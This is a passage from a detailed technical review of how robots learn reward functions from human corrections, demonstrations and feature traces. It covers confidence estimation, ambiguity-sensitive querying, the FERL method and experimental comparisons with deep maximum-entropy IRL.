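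The researchers then tested the method live with 12 participants, mostly from technical backgrounds. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in two others. For each fault, it had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. They measured *regret*, the gap between the feature totals of the robot's trajectory and those of a target trajectory that participants had seen beforehand. When the robot lacked the feature, estimating confidence gave significantly lower regret than the standard update (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, there was no significant difference (p = 0.9991), although 12 people are too few to show that the methods are equally good. In a questionnaire, participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence method. The 2020 paper reports the same correction experiments as the 2018 one, so it does not replicate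 them.

The robot avoids learning the wrong thing, but it still carries the cup at the wrong angle after the owner corrects it, so she has to keep pushing.

A second weakness is calibration. The formula penalises the absolute amount of wasted effort, so a push of size 10 in the same direction as the near-vertical one gives β̂ = 1/(100 − 96.04), or about 0.25, a quarter of the earlier value. A strong or impatient owner would look less comprehensible than a gentle one with the same aim, unless the calibration data include people who push as hard. Bobu and colleagues suggest using a few simulated trajectories to choose ε for demonstrations, but they had no automatic way to set the parameters for corrections. One of these controls how much the known features should vary when a push is unrelated to them. If it is too high or too low, the robot reverts to learning from every push.

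### Missing or underspecified?

A robot can have closeness to the laptop in its feature set and still carry coffee over the keyboard. Suppose the owner cares about the laptop but concentrates on keeping the cup upright during three demonstrations, and the cup passes the laptop at 10 cm, 40 cm and 70 cm. A large weight on keeping the cup upright explains these demonstrations well, so confidence can be high and the robot doesn't detect a problem. Ordinary IRL then gives closeness to the laptop a weight near zero.

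The laptop is an *underspecified* feature here because the robot has the feature, but the demonstrations provide too little evidence about its weight. When a feature is *missing*, no choice of weights can express what the owner wants, so the robot needs a new feature. An underspecified feature is easier to fix because the robot only needs better evidence about its weight, and it can name the feature when it asks for that evidence.

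Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a method around this possibility, which they call Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. It replaces the single β with one for each feature:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …).

Each βᵢ now represents how much attention the person paid to feature i. The term for closeness to the laptop vanishes if she ignored the laptop while demonstrating (βᵢ = 0), even if θᵢ is −3, and it also vanishes if she doesn't mind coffee above her laptop (θᵢ = 0). Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability of a demonstration, so no number of demonstrations given in the same state of mind can distinguish inattention from indifference. Fixing the length of θ solved the scaling problem for a single β, but it doesn't help here because each βᵢ can offset a change in its own θᵢ.

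### Variance as a clue

The more carefully the owner controls a feature, the less its value varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot therefore computes the variance of each feature across demonstrations. For the distances of 10, 40 and 70 cm, the mean is 40 cm and the variance is (900 + 0 + 900)/2 = 900 cm².

Whether a variance of 900 is high depends on the feature and the room. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate many demonstrators, some of whom optimise the feature while others ignore it, and record each group's variances as *reference distributions*. If a variance of 900 is six times as likely among simulated demonstrators who ignore the laptop as among those who avoid it, a robot that started with even odds would put the probability that the owner ignored the laptop at 6/7, or 86%.

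The full method does this for every possible set U of neglected features at once:

P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) × the product, over all features, of the likelihood of each variance given whether U contains the feature.

The robot selects the most probable set of features. Four features have 16 subsets and eight have 256, so the computation grows quickly. Features that people rarely care about, such as distance to an apple on the table, also vary a lot and would trigger pointless questions. To avoid both problems, a language model first uses the task description to remove candidates that seem irrelevant. This filtering would prevent an owner with an unusual concern about the apple from expressing it.

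The robot asks the owner about the remaining features with a fixed template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests a few more demonstrations with that in mind. The question draws her attention to the feature, which more demonstrations of the original kind would not do. She cares about the distance if she now keeps well clear of the laptop, and probably doesn't if she still passes at any distance.

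The learning step has to account for this change, so the robot sets β low for the features it asked about and high for the rest in the original demonstrations, and does the reverse in the new ones. It then fits a single θ to both groups by maximum likelihood. The owner's careless distances from the laptop in the first group are then only weak evidence that the laptop doesn't matter. Likewise, if the owner tilts the cup while concentrating on the laptop in the second group, that is only weak evidence that keeping the cup upright doesn't matter.

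The variance test can miss some underspecified features. Merker and colleagues mention that a feature can be underspecified because it stayed constant throughout the demonstrations, for example when an obstacle stands at the edge of the workspace. Such a feature has low variance, which the test treats as a sign that the person handled it with care. In the three demonstrations with the laptop on the left, closeness to the laptop and being on the left were both constant, so the test gives the robot no reason to ask about either. The test also assumes that features vary independently, which is false for features of nearby objects on a crowded table.

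### Does asking help?

The simulated experiments used a Jaco arm carrying coffee, with four features: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to a person and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more about whichever features the robot asked about. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by taking the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest and averaging their ground-truth reward, which the researchers had defined in advance. When the demonstrator neglected one feature, the method did better than asking about random features in all four cases, and it came close to a version that was given the identity of the neglected feature. When the demonstrator neglected two, the method's advantage varied by pair. It still matched or beat the random baselines after the researchers added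 four irrelevant objects.

The simulation suits the method well because the simulated demonstrator either optimised a feature or ignored it completely, and the researchers built the reference distributions from the same two cases. Real people's attention to a feature varies, sometimes within a single trajectory.

In the user study, 12 people guiding a real Franka arm replaced the simulated demonstrator. The researchers told them all four aims at the start, so everyone had a reason to care about every feature. The study began with a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected either the person or the laptop, and each participant gave three more for each task under three conditions. In the first condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance; in the second, it acted out what it had learned before asking; and in the third, it named the feature it was unsure about.

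| Condition | Change in normalised reward | Workload score | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Naming the feature was the only condition that improved the reward on average, and its advantage over the other two conditions was significant (p < 0.001). The gain was small on a scale where 1 is the full range of test trajectories. Workload and preferences did not differ significantly.

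The source of the gain is less clear than it looks in the table. Only the demonstrations in the third condition received the special weights, on the grounds that the robot knew what people were attending to only in that condition. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weights in every condition, the differences were no longer significant. Without the special weights, even the demonstrations given after a feature was named made the reward slightly worse (−0.017). So the question helped mainly by telling the robot how to interpret the demonstrations. There is some evidence that the question also changed the demonstrations, since participants who heard the feature named mostly reported concentrating on it, while those who watched the robot often picked the wrong one.

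The robot also named the correct feature every time because the researchers supplied it. The study therefore tests the question and the reweighted learning with real people, but the variance test has been tried only in simulation.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up published in October, measured the effect of a mistaken diagnosis. The robot shows the owner two trajectories and asks which she prefers, instead of asking for new demonstrations. To form its starting belief, it keeps what the demonstrations taught about well-covered features, discards what they suggested about neglected ones, and holds the weights of irrelevant ones near zero. The most informative comparisons are then between trajectories that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard way of choosing comparisons by an average of 13.0% after five questions and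 11.3% after ten, and by 30.8% in the most favourable case. But when the variance test wrongly flagged a well-taught feature, the robot discarded good information and started from a worse reward, which took several answers to repair.

In a study with 12 participants, both the revised starting belief and an explanation naming the neglected feature significantly improved the learned reward. The researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis. Participants rated the physical demand at 3.8, compared with 31.7 from a separate group who had guided the arm by hand in the earlier study, but overall workload was not significantly lower. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Simulations with one neglected feature supported this concern. Explained questions improved the learned reward at first, but it then declined because answers about the laptop alone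 don't show how to weigh it against keeping the cup upright.

Both versions of the method assume that an engineer or a language model has already supplied a list of candidate features. If closeness to the laptop is not on the list, the robot can't compute a variance for it or name it in a question. The only warning the robot can get is then low confidence, which doesn't identify what is missing. Bobu and colleagues have the robot respond by asking the owner to teach it the new feature directly.

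## How can a person teach a robot a new feature?

The simplest way to teach a feature would be for the owner to rate the arm's closeness to the laptop from 0 to 1 in many positions, and for the robot to fit a function to her ratings by regression. Bobu and colleagues rejected this because the robot would need far more ratings than anyone would want to give, and because people are unreliable when they put numbers on their preferences. The owner might rate the same position 0.6 in the morning and 0.4 in the afternoon, but she would rarely be wrong about which of two positions is closer to the laptop.

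*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL) learns features from such comparisons and gets hundreds of comparisons from a single movement of the arm. The owner can use it when the robot has too little confidence that its current features explain her push, or before the robot starts work.

### Giving a feature trace

The owner places the robot's hand directly above the middle of the laptop and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. The states the robot records on the way, s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, form a *feature trace*. Closeness is highest in the first state and never rises after that:

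φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever i < j.

She then repeats the movement from other heights and in other directions. FERL assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest, so where she stops determines the distance at which the feature reaches its minimum. If she stops 30 cm from the laptop on every side, closeness should fall to its minimum at about 30 cm.

Bobu and colleagues taught other features in the same way:

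| Feature | Where a trace starts | Where it ends | What varies between traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the laptop | Above the middle of the laptop | At a comfortable distance | Direction and height |
| Height above the table | High above the table | At the table | Starting position |
| Tilt of the cup | Cup upside down | Cup upright | Starting position of the arm |
| Closeness to a person | Right in front of the person | On an imagined ellipse, further out in front than at the sides | Direction |

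The traces don't determine whether a feature is good or bad. An owner who wanted the cup to stay above her laptop could give the same traces, and only the reward weight would differ.

### Training the network

FERL represents the new feature with a neural network, φ_ψ(s), where ψ stands for the network's parameters. The network takes the raw state as input, has two layers of 64 units and produces one positive number. To train it, FERL converts its values for two states, s and s′, into the probability that s has more of the feature:

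P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ_ψ(s)) / (exp(φ_ψ(s)) + exp(φ_ψ(s′)))

This is the noisily rational model for a choice between two options, with a feature in place of the reward. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model. If two states have equal values, the probability is 0.5, and if one state's value is higher by 1, its probability is 0.73. The probability never reaches 1, so a brief waver of the owner's hand back towards the laptop doesn't necessarily rule out the right function.

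The first part of the training objective is an *ordering loss*, which covers every pair in which s comes before s′ on the same trace:

L_ord(ψ) = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′).

Suppose the network gives the earlier of two states a value of 0.2 and the later one 0.6. The probability of the correct order is 0.40, and the pair adds 0.91 to the loss. If the values are swapped, the probability rises to 0.60 and the pair adds 0.51. Gradient descent adjusts ψ to reduce the total loss.

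The ordering loss compares states only within a trace. It would allow one trace to run from 5 down to 3 and another from 2 down to 0. The end of the first trace, 30 cm from the laptop, would then count as closer than the start of the second, directly above the keyboard. FERL therefore adds an *equivalence loss*, which pairs the start of each trace with the start of every other trace, and the ends likewise:

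L_equiv(ψ) = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)].

This loss is smallest when the network gives both states the same feature value, in which case the pair adds 1.39 to the loss. If the values differ by 2, the pair adds 2.25. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the difference between the two values directly, but this worked less well.

The equivalence loss is also why the traces start at different heights. If one trace starts 10 cm above the laptop and another starts 50 cm above it, equating the two starts teaches the network that height makes no difference. Without such a pair, the network could learn the straight-line distance to the laptop, and the robot might treat a cup held high over the keyboard as safe.

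The complete objective is

L(ψ) = L_ord(ψ) + λL_equiv(ψ),

where λ sets how much the second part counts. The ordering loss keeps falling as the gaps between values widen, so the network's output has no natural scale. FERL rescales it using the highest and lowest outputs in the training data. A weight of −2 on one feature and −1 on another then reflects how much each matters, rather than how large the networks' outputs happen to be.

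A trace determines the order of feature values much better than their spacing. In a trace of three states, with the first value fixed at 1 and the last at 0, the ordering loss is smallest when the middle value is 0.5, whether the middle state lies 5 cm or 25 cm from the laptop, because the formula contains no distances. If the robot records states at regular intervals, an owner who lingers over the laptop and then moves away quickly will teach a closeness feature whose value drops too early. Several traces at different speeds should partly correct this. The spacing matters because the robot adds up feature values along its path and weighs the total against other features.

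### Traces that start or end part-way

For some features, no path takes the value steadily from highest to lowest. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a robot that should avoid passing above either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, avoid passing between them. A trace that starts between the objects and moves out to the side starts at an intermediate value, so treating that value as equal to the value above an object would teach the robot the wrong function.

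For such traces, the teacher can give *relative values* v₀ and vₙ for the start and the end, as percentages of the feature's range. The defaults are 100% and 0%. Before comparing starts with starts and ends with ends, FERL adjusts the network's values:

start: φ_ψ(s₀) + (1 − v₀) × range  
end: φ_ψ(sₙ) − vₙ × range

If the range is 1 and the teacher says that a trace starts at 50%, FERL adds 0.5 to the value of that start. The equivalence loss is then smallest when the start's unadjusted value is 0.5 below the value at a position above an object. With this method, the teacher gives some of the numbers that FERL was designed to avoid, but at most two per trace.

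### How much data is in ten traces?

A trace of 31 states contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces give 4,650. Pairing the ten starts with each other and the ten ends with each other adds 45 + 45 = 90 equivalence pairs. Traces average 31 states in the journal version of the paper. The 2021 conference version gives 39 for the corresponding experiment, which would raise the number of ordered pairs to 7,410.

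These totals overstate how much the owner has taught. The order of the 30 neighbouring pairs on a trace determines the order of the other 435, and all 4,650 pairs come from ten movements of one arm. The extra pairs give gradient descent more training examples, but they add no information about places where she never moved the arm.

Because there were far fewer equivalence pairs than ordered pairs, training could settle on a function that gave very different values to the starts of different traces, and likewise to their ends. Bobu and colleagues therefore entered each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10. For ten traces of 31 states, this gives the 90 equivalence pairs a combined weight of 90 × 5 × 10 = 4,500, almost the same as that of the ordered pairs.

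### Learning a feature in the middle of a task

In the online version of FERL, the robot already has some features and is carrying out the task when the owner pushes it. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate its confidence from the push. If confidence is above the threshold, skip to step 4.
2. Pause and ask the owner for feature traces.
3. Train a network on the traces and add the new feature to the feature set with a weight of zero.
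4. Update the weights using the original push.
5. Plan a new trajectory under the updated reward and continue.

A weight of zero leaves the reward as it was. At that point, the robot can measure closeness to the laptop but has no evidence about whether the owner wants more of it or less. The push that started the lesson supplies this evidence. The robot applies the update of Bajcsy and colleagues to the planned trajectory τ and the deformed one, τ_H:

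θ ← θ + α × (Φ(τ_H) − Φ(τ)).

Bobu and colleagues use a minus sign here, as in the update for demonstrations, which is correct if the weights apply to costs. Their experiments fit that reading because they give features the robot should avoid a true weight of +10. If the weights apply to rewards, the sign should be plus.

The two coffee routes show what the new feature changes. The route over the laptop has a closeness total of 2 and a length total of 4, while the route around it has totals of 0 and 5. The robot starts with only the length feature, which has a weight of −1, and the owner's push moves the robot from the first route to the second. The step size α is 0.5.

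| | Without the new feature | After learning closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on closeness after the push | None | 0 + 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1 |
| Weight on length after the push | −1 + 0.5 × (5 − 4) = −0.5 | −1 |
| Reward of the route over the laptop | −2 | −6 |
| Reward of the detour | −2.5 | −5 |
| Route the robot now prefers | Over the laptop | Detour |

The weight on length stays the same in the right-hand column because FERL updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, which after a lesson is the newly learned one. Bobu and colleagues took this rule from earlier work showing that people find it easier to correct one feature at a time. The rule also preserves what the robot already knew about length, which the owner didn't mean to correct.

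She doesn't have to push the arm again, because the robot recorded her first push. The arm moved while she gave the traces, so the researchers return it to the last position recorded before the lesson, and it continues from there on the new trajectory.

The algorithm has no step that checks whether the new feature explains the push. If the owner's traces were poor, the robot would still add the feature and change its weight. Bobu and colleagues suggest running the confidence test again with the enlarged feature set, or showing the owner the learned feature and letting her reject it, but leave both to future work.

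### Teaching every feature first

In the offline version, the robot starts with no features. This suits a designer preparing a robot for sale or an owner setting one up at home. The person teaches one feature at a time, giving a separate set of traces for each, and the robot trains a separate network on each set. After teaching all the features, the person demonstrates the task.

The robot finds the feature weights by maximum entropy IRL. It plans its own trajectories between the starts and goals of the person's demonstrations and compares them with the demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues repeat this for 50 rounds. If the person has taught three features, the demonstrations only have to determine three weights.

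The features could also be used with any other feature-based method of learning a reward, such as asking the owner which of two trajectories she prefers. Bobu and colleagues chose a weighted sum to keep the number of reward parameters small, but a more flexible function of the same features would also work in principle.

The offline version depends on the teacher thinking of every feature beforehand, just as hand-made feature sets depend on their designers. Bobu and colleagues say this is why they also developed the online version. The owner can combine the two by teaching the obvious features at the start and the rest when a correction reveals that one is missing.

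### Why not ask for more demonstrations?

The owner could instead spend the same time demonstrating the task, and a deep IRL method could learn the reward directly from raw state. Bobu and colleagues give three reasons to expect traces to work better.

A demonstration reflects both which features matter and how much each one matters, so a network that learns a reward from raw state has to learn both at once. A feature trace is about a single feature, so the person giving it can ignore everything else.

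Traces also cover states that good demonstrations avoid. An owner who wants to protect her laptop never demonstrates carrying coffee above it, so her demonstrations contain no states from the region where the reward is lowest. Deep IRL can learn that her demonstrations enter this region less often than its current reward predicts, but it has to infer the region's shape from where they don't go. Her traces start in the middle of the region. They can also pass through states that are far from the laptop but bad for another reason, such as being too close to a person, which helps separate the two features.

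The third reason is that a trace orders its states by feature value, while a demonstration provides evidence only about a trajectory's total reward. The route over the laptop has a closeness total of 2, which could come from two states with a value of 1 each or from one state with a value of 2. Demonstrations that avoid this route can't distinguish these cases. A trace that passes through both states shows which has the higher value.

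These are reasons to expect an advantage, but the experiments comparing FERL with deep IRL have to show how large it is. Demonstrations have their own advantage, because each one provides some evidence about every feature and the trade-offs between them, while ten traces about the laptop provide none about the table. Teaching features separately therefore helps when a feature is hard to learn from raw state and the person can name it. It helps less when the reward depends only on height above the table, which is already close to a raw coordinate.

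### What traces leave ambiguous

Learning the feature separately reduces the problem, but the network can still learn to respond to the laptop's place on the table instead of the laptop itself if the laptop is in the same place in every trace. To teach a feature that had to work with the laptop in new places, Bobu and colleagues recorded traces with the laptop in various positions.

Moving the laptop is not enough to teach the feature if something else always moves with it. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) simulated a scene with a laptop that the robot needed to avoid next to a cup that it didn't. They compared FERL with three network designs of their own. When the traces moved only the robot, all four gave high values to the area around both objects, and none learned that the laptop was the one that mattered.

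The remedy is to hold the robot's motion fixed and let the person move the objects. The robot replays its path while the person drags the laptop away, so any change in the feature must come from the laptop. One of the new designs, which describes every object by its position relative to the robot's hand, then learned a feature close to the true one. For this network, moving the laptop to the left is the same as moving the hand to the right, so it can learn from both kinds of trace. FERL could not learn the feature even from the new traces. Its input has the hand and object positions as separate coordinates, and nothing in the network links a movement of one to a movement of the other.

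Ngui and colleagues also added *no-preference traces*, along which the feature should keep the same value. These help teach conditional preferences, such as keeping an open cup away from the laptop but letting a closed one pass over it. The teacher gives ordinary traces with the open cup and no-preference traces with the closed one. FERL learned the same feature for both cups because its input does not include whether a cup is open. Two of the new designs came close to zero error for the closed cup. The researchers generated all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study, so it is unclear whether people would think of moving the laptop instead of the robot.

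### What the teacher has to do

FERL requires the owner to know which feature she wants to teach. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fair assumption in the online version, because she has just pushed the arm for a reason. She also has to find a state where the feature is highest and a path along which it steadily falls. That is easy for closeness to an object but harder for slowing down near one, since that feature depends on speed as well as position. Features that switch on at a sharp boundary are cumbersome to teach this way, and for something as abstract as comfort, she may not know where to start.

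A person's traces have to differ from one another. Ten copies of the same trace teach the robot no more than one, and traces that all leave the laptop on the left teach it little about the laptop's right side. To help them give varied traces, participants in the user study of Bobu and colleagues watched an instruction video, read a manual with examples of good and bad traces, and practised for ten minutes with feedback. In future versions, the robot could help by training several networks on the same traces and asking for a new trace from a state where the networks' outputs differ.

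The owner also has to put the robot into the states she wants it to avoid, with the cup over the keyboard or upside down, so the cup should be empty. Ngui and colleagues collect traces with a virtual robot in extended reality, partly because a virtual arm can't damage anything.

Engineers have to do some of the preparation. The robot needs to know where the objects are, and Bobu and colleagues assumed that it did, though a vision system could supply the positions. The raw state, a full description of the arm and the objects, contained 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and networks trained on it often picked up spurious correlations. The researchers reduced it to 36 numbers but still had to train each feature on either positions alone or the hand's rotation alone. An automatic test that tried both inputs on held-out traces chose correctly about 85% of the time. Without this test, somebody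 has to tell the robot whether the new feature concerns the cup's position or its tilt.

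## Does teaching features first give better rewards?

The main evidence comes from experiments that Bobu and colleagues presented at a conference in March 2021 and extended in a 2022 journal article. They first measured how well FERL learns a feature the teacher has in mind. They then compared rewards built on taught features with rewards from ME-IRL, a version of maximum entropy IRL in which a neural network learns the reward from demonstrations and raw state.

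### How accurate are the taught features?

An expert who knew how the algorithm works taught six features to a real seven-jointed JACO arm. The first four were height above the table, tilt of the cup, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person. The fifth was closeness to the laptop again, but the researchers tested it with the laptop somewhere it had never been during teaching. The sixth, "between objects", was for passing above or between two objects. The expert gave 20 traces for each of the first four features and 40 for each of the other two. The researchers trained networks on random subsets of these traces, ten times for each subset size.

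To score a learned feature, they sampled 10,000 states from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. They averaged the squared difference between the learned and true values, then divided the result by the same average for untrained networks. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is as bad as an untrained network.

FERL did far better than an untrained network when it had the largest number of traces (F(1,113) = 372.0, p < .0001). An F statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, so chance rarely produces a large one. The error also fell as the number of traces rose (F(8,526) = 21.1, p < .0001). Four traces were enough to learn height above the table and closeness to the laptop. With ten traces, FERL learned the general shape of "between objects" but missed its finer structure. It captured that structure only when the researchers reduced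 the input to the positions of the hand and the two objects.

An untrained network is an easy baseline to beat, since even a function that always returned zero would be right about closeness to the laptop over much of the arm's reach, where the true value is zero beyond 30 cm. Bobu and colleagues' maps of the learned features are more convincing, because most of them closely resemble the true ones. They describe only "between objects" as less accurate, so the laptop feature seems to have stayed accurate with the laptop in its new position.

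### Can novices teach them?

For the user study, the researchers recruited 12 people from their campus. All had a technical background, and 11 were men. The pandemic prevented sessions with the real arm, so participants used a mouse to drag a simulated one. After practising on another feature, each person gave ten traces for each of three features: height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person. The researchers compared the results with those from untrained networks and from features that the researchers had taught in the same simulator.

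The type of teacher made a clear difference (F(2,103) = 132.8, p < .0001). Novice-taught features had much lower errors than untrained networks (p < .0001), and their errors did not differ significantly from those of expert-taught features (p = .0964). If there were no real gap between novices and experts, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, so the result doesn't establish a gap, but it is hardly evidence that novices are as good as experts. Bobu and colleagues expected novices to do somewhat worse. The expert group was also not a plain random sample, since the researchers picked sets of traces that gave errors similar to those from the real arm.

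In questionnaires, participants reported that they had a good idea of which traces to give. There was weaker evidence that they found the teaching effortless, and several blamed the mouse for the difficulty. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the results (p = .001). A robot might therefore ask its owner how well the teaching went before it adds the feature, although a subgroup of 12 people is weak evidence for such a rule.

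The researchers told participants which feature to teach and showed them a three-dimensional picture of it beforehand. The study didn't test whether people could work out what to teach without this help, as an owner would have to after pushing the robot arm away from her laptop.

### Three ways to score a reward

A good feature is only useful if it leads to a good reward. Bobu and colleagues compared learned rewards with the ground-truth reward, which they had defined in advance, using three measures:

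- *Reward error* compares the rewards state by state. The researchers computed both rewards in the 10,000 test states, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, and averaged the squared differences. Rescaling is fair because multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount in every state, doesn't change which trajectory is best when all trajectories have the same number of states.
- *Behaviour* compares the resulting trajectories. For 100 random pairs of start and goal, a planner found the best trajectory under the learned reward. The researchers scored it with the ground-truth reward and divided by the score of the truly best trajectory. All the rewards were negative, so a ratio of 1 is ideal and a ratio of 2 means twice the penalty.
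- *Test probability* is the probability that the noisily rational model assigns to 100 truly optimal trajectories under the learned reward. The researchers fitted β separately for each method, so neither lost out because its reward had a different scale.

The measures can disagree. For example, suppose two equally long routes lead to the coffee's destination. One passes through two states above the laptop, and the other through one state close to a person. The ground-truth reward is −1 in each of these three states and 0 elsewhere, so the routes score −2 and −1, respectively. The test set has ten states, including these three states and two others in a far corner that neither route crosses.

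| Learned reward | Reward error | Route chosen | Behaviour ratio | Probability of the better route (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the ground truth | 0 | Past the person | 1 | 0.73 |
| Only −0.55 above the laptop | 0.04 | Past the person | 1 | 0.52 |
| Only −0.45 above the laptop | 0.06 | Over the laptop | 2 | 0.48 |
| Correct on both routes, but −1 in the far corner | 0.20 | Past the person | 1 | 0.73 |

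The rewards with −0.55 and −0.45 above the laptop have similar errors but lead to opposite routes, because the route depends on whether the value is above or below −0.5. The reward with the mistaken corner has the largest error but still produces perfect behaviour. It would cause problems only if a later task took the arm into that corner. Test probability shows how close the robot came to choosing the other route. At −0.55 it chooses the correct route, but a slightly larger error would make it choose the wrong one.

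### When one feature is missing

The first comparison with ME-IRL used the online setting, where the robot already has some features and lacks one. In each of three tasks, the robot started with cup tilt and one relevant feature. The missing feature was closeness to the laptop, height above the table or closeness to a person, depending on the task. The ground-truth cost weights were 0 for tilt and 10 for each of the other two features. Tilt was included to test whether the methods would learn to ignore it.

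FERL received up to ten feature traces and a push. ME-IRL received up to ten demonstrations, which the researchers chose to be informative. Some concentrated on the missing feature, some on the known one and some on both. The researchers also gave the ME-IRL network the known features, so it only had to learn the missing part from raw state. Demonstrations averaged 61 states and traces 31, so ME-IRL received about twice as many recorded states.

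FERL had lower reward error than ME-IRL at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < .0001). Maps of the learned rewards showed that ME-IRL roughly located the laptop or the person, but surrounded them with a broad region of low reward and did not capture the trade-off between the features. FERL's trajectories were also better under the ground-truth reward (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = .0001), and it gave the truly optimal trajectories a higher probability.

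The very large F statistic for reward error comes from about 600 learned rewards, but the researchers trained them all on subsets of a few small collections of expert traces and demonstrations. It shows that FERL's advantage did not depend on which of these traces and demonstrations the robot received, but it provides little evidence about whether the advantage would hold for a different teacher.

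FERL's error fell steadily with more traces, while ME-IRL's showed no such trend. ME-IRL's results also varied more with the particular demonstrations it received (F(1,4) = 12.1, p = .025). Bobu and colleagues conclude that the network probably overfitted and accept that many more demonstrations might fix this. Poor tuning could produce the same pattern, and the researchers tried only a few settings for each method before keeping the best. But ME-IRL learned a good reward in later tests when the task was simple enough, so a broken baseline is unlikely.

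The researchers then repeated the comparison using features that novices had taught in the simulator. An expert again supplied the corrections that set the weights, and ME-IRL used the same expert demonstrations from the real arm as before. FERL still had a clearly lower reward error (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < .0001). This is probably the most impressive result in the two papers, since only FERL was put at a disadvantage. The comparison measured only reward error, so we don't know how much better the robot would have behaved.

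### Building the whole reward from taught features

The 2022 article added three tasks in the offline setting, where the robot starts with no features. The relevant features had equal weight. The table gives the largest amount of data for each method. The totals are calculated from average lengths of 64 states per demonstration and 31 per trace.

| Features in the ground-truth reward | Data for ME-IRL | Data for FERL |
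|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 10 demonstrations (about 640 states) | 10 traces and 1 demonstration (about 370 states) |
| Height and closeness to the laptop | 20 demonstrations (about 1,280 states) | 20 traces and 2 demonstrations (about 750 states) |
| Height, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person | 30 demonstrations (about 1,920 states) | 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (about 1,120 states) |

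Over the three tasks combined, FERL again had the lower reward error (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < .0001). But when only height mattered, ME-IRL learned a good reward once it had enough demonstrations, and its trajectories were as good as FERL's, unsurprisingly, since height is nearly a raw coordinate. With two or three features, ME-IRL again learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but did not weight the features correctly.

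The evidence about behaviour is weaker here than in the online setting. Across all three tasks, the difference between the methods was not significant. Bobu and colleagues suspected that including the height task obscured an effect, so they tested the other two alone, which gave F(1,397) = 5.75. They report a p-value of .0097, but the F statistic corresponds to about .017, which is still below the usual threshold of .05. This result is less persuasive than one from a test planned in advance, because they chose to leave out the height task after seeing the first result. Test probability followed the same pattern, with similar values for both methods on the height task and higher values for FERL on the other two.

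When novices taught all the features and expert demonstrations set the weights, FERL's rewards no longer had significantly lower error than ME-IRL's. In the online tasks, only one feature was imperfect, and engineers had programmed the others exactly. In this test, every feature in the harder tasks was imperfect, and errors in the features can also distort the weights. Suppose the learned measure of closeness to the laptop peaks 20 cm to one side of the real laptop. An expert who carefully avoids the real laptop may carry the cup through the false peak, and the robot will then infer that closeness matters less than it does.

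Bobu and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the novices used a mouse in a simulator while ME-IRL had an expert's demonstrations from the real arm. They expect better results from novices who can guide the arm by hand. That is plausible, but they have not shown it. So far, the offline version has been shown to have an advantage only with expert teachers.

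A further control showed that a short list of features doesn't help if they are the wrong features. The researchers replaced the taught features with up to ten random ones, computed by untrained networks, and fitted a weighted sum of them. This version never did better than deep ME-IRL, even on the height task, where adding more random features reduced the error.

### Was the comparison fair?

The researchers deliberately helped ME-IRL by giving it varied demonstrations and more recorded states. But matching the number of states is only one way to equalise human input. They did not compare how long people needed to give ten traces and ten demonstrations, or how tiring each was. A state in a trace also carries more information than a state in a demonstration, because its position in the order matters.

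FERL and ME-IRL differ in the data people provide and in how the algorithm uses it. Every laptop trace started directly above the laptop, but only some of the demonstrations did. FERL also learned the feature separately from its weight. Either difference could explain FERL's better rewards. Training a single raw-state network on both demonstrations and traces could separate the two explanations. If that network matched FERL, the improvement would be due to the traces rather than to learning features first. Bobu and colleagues did not include this control.

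The tasks also suited FERL's assumptions. The ground-truth reward was a weighted sum of exactly the features that the teacher taught or the robot already knew. Real preferences may not have this form. For example, an owner might care about the laptop only when the cup is full, which a weighted sum of the two features can't express. The researchers named the features themselves and gave the robot exact positions for every object. The reward tasks used the version of the laptop feature in which the laptop stayed in the same position for training and testing. They therefore tested new arm positions, starts and goals, but not whether the reward still worked after the laptop moved, which is a main reason to want a transferable reward.

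*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) presents an alternative to ME-IRL for learning a reward from raw state. It trains a reward network on demonstrations, corrections, and preferences (a person's rankings of several robot trajectories). The algorithm makes slightly deformed copies of what the person did and trains the network to give the original a higher reward than the copies. The copies serve as explicit examples of worse behaviour, which demonstrations alone don't supply. The network can also take known features as inputs alongside the raw state, so a designer doesn't have to choose between the two.

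In simulations and a user study, Mehta and Losey found that their method learned tasks more accurately than existing ones, particularly when the robot faced an objective it had not been prepared for. Bobu and colleagues designed FERL for this situation. A network with such varied input should be harder for FERL to outperform than ME-IRL, and its success weakens any general claim that learning rewards from raw state takes too much data to be practical.

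### Tests by another laboratory

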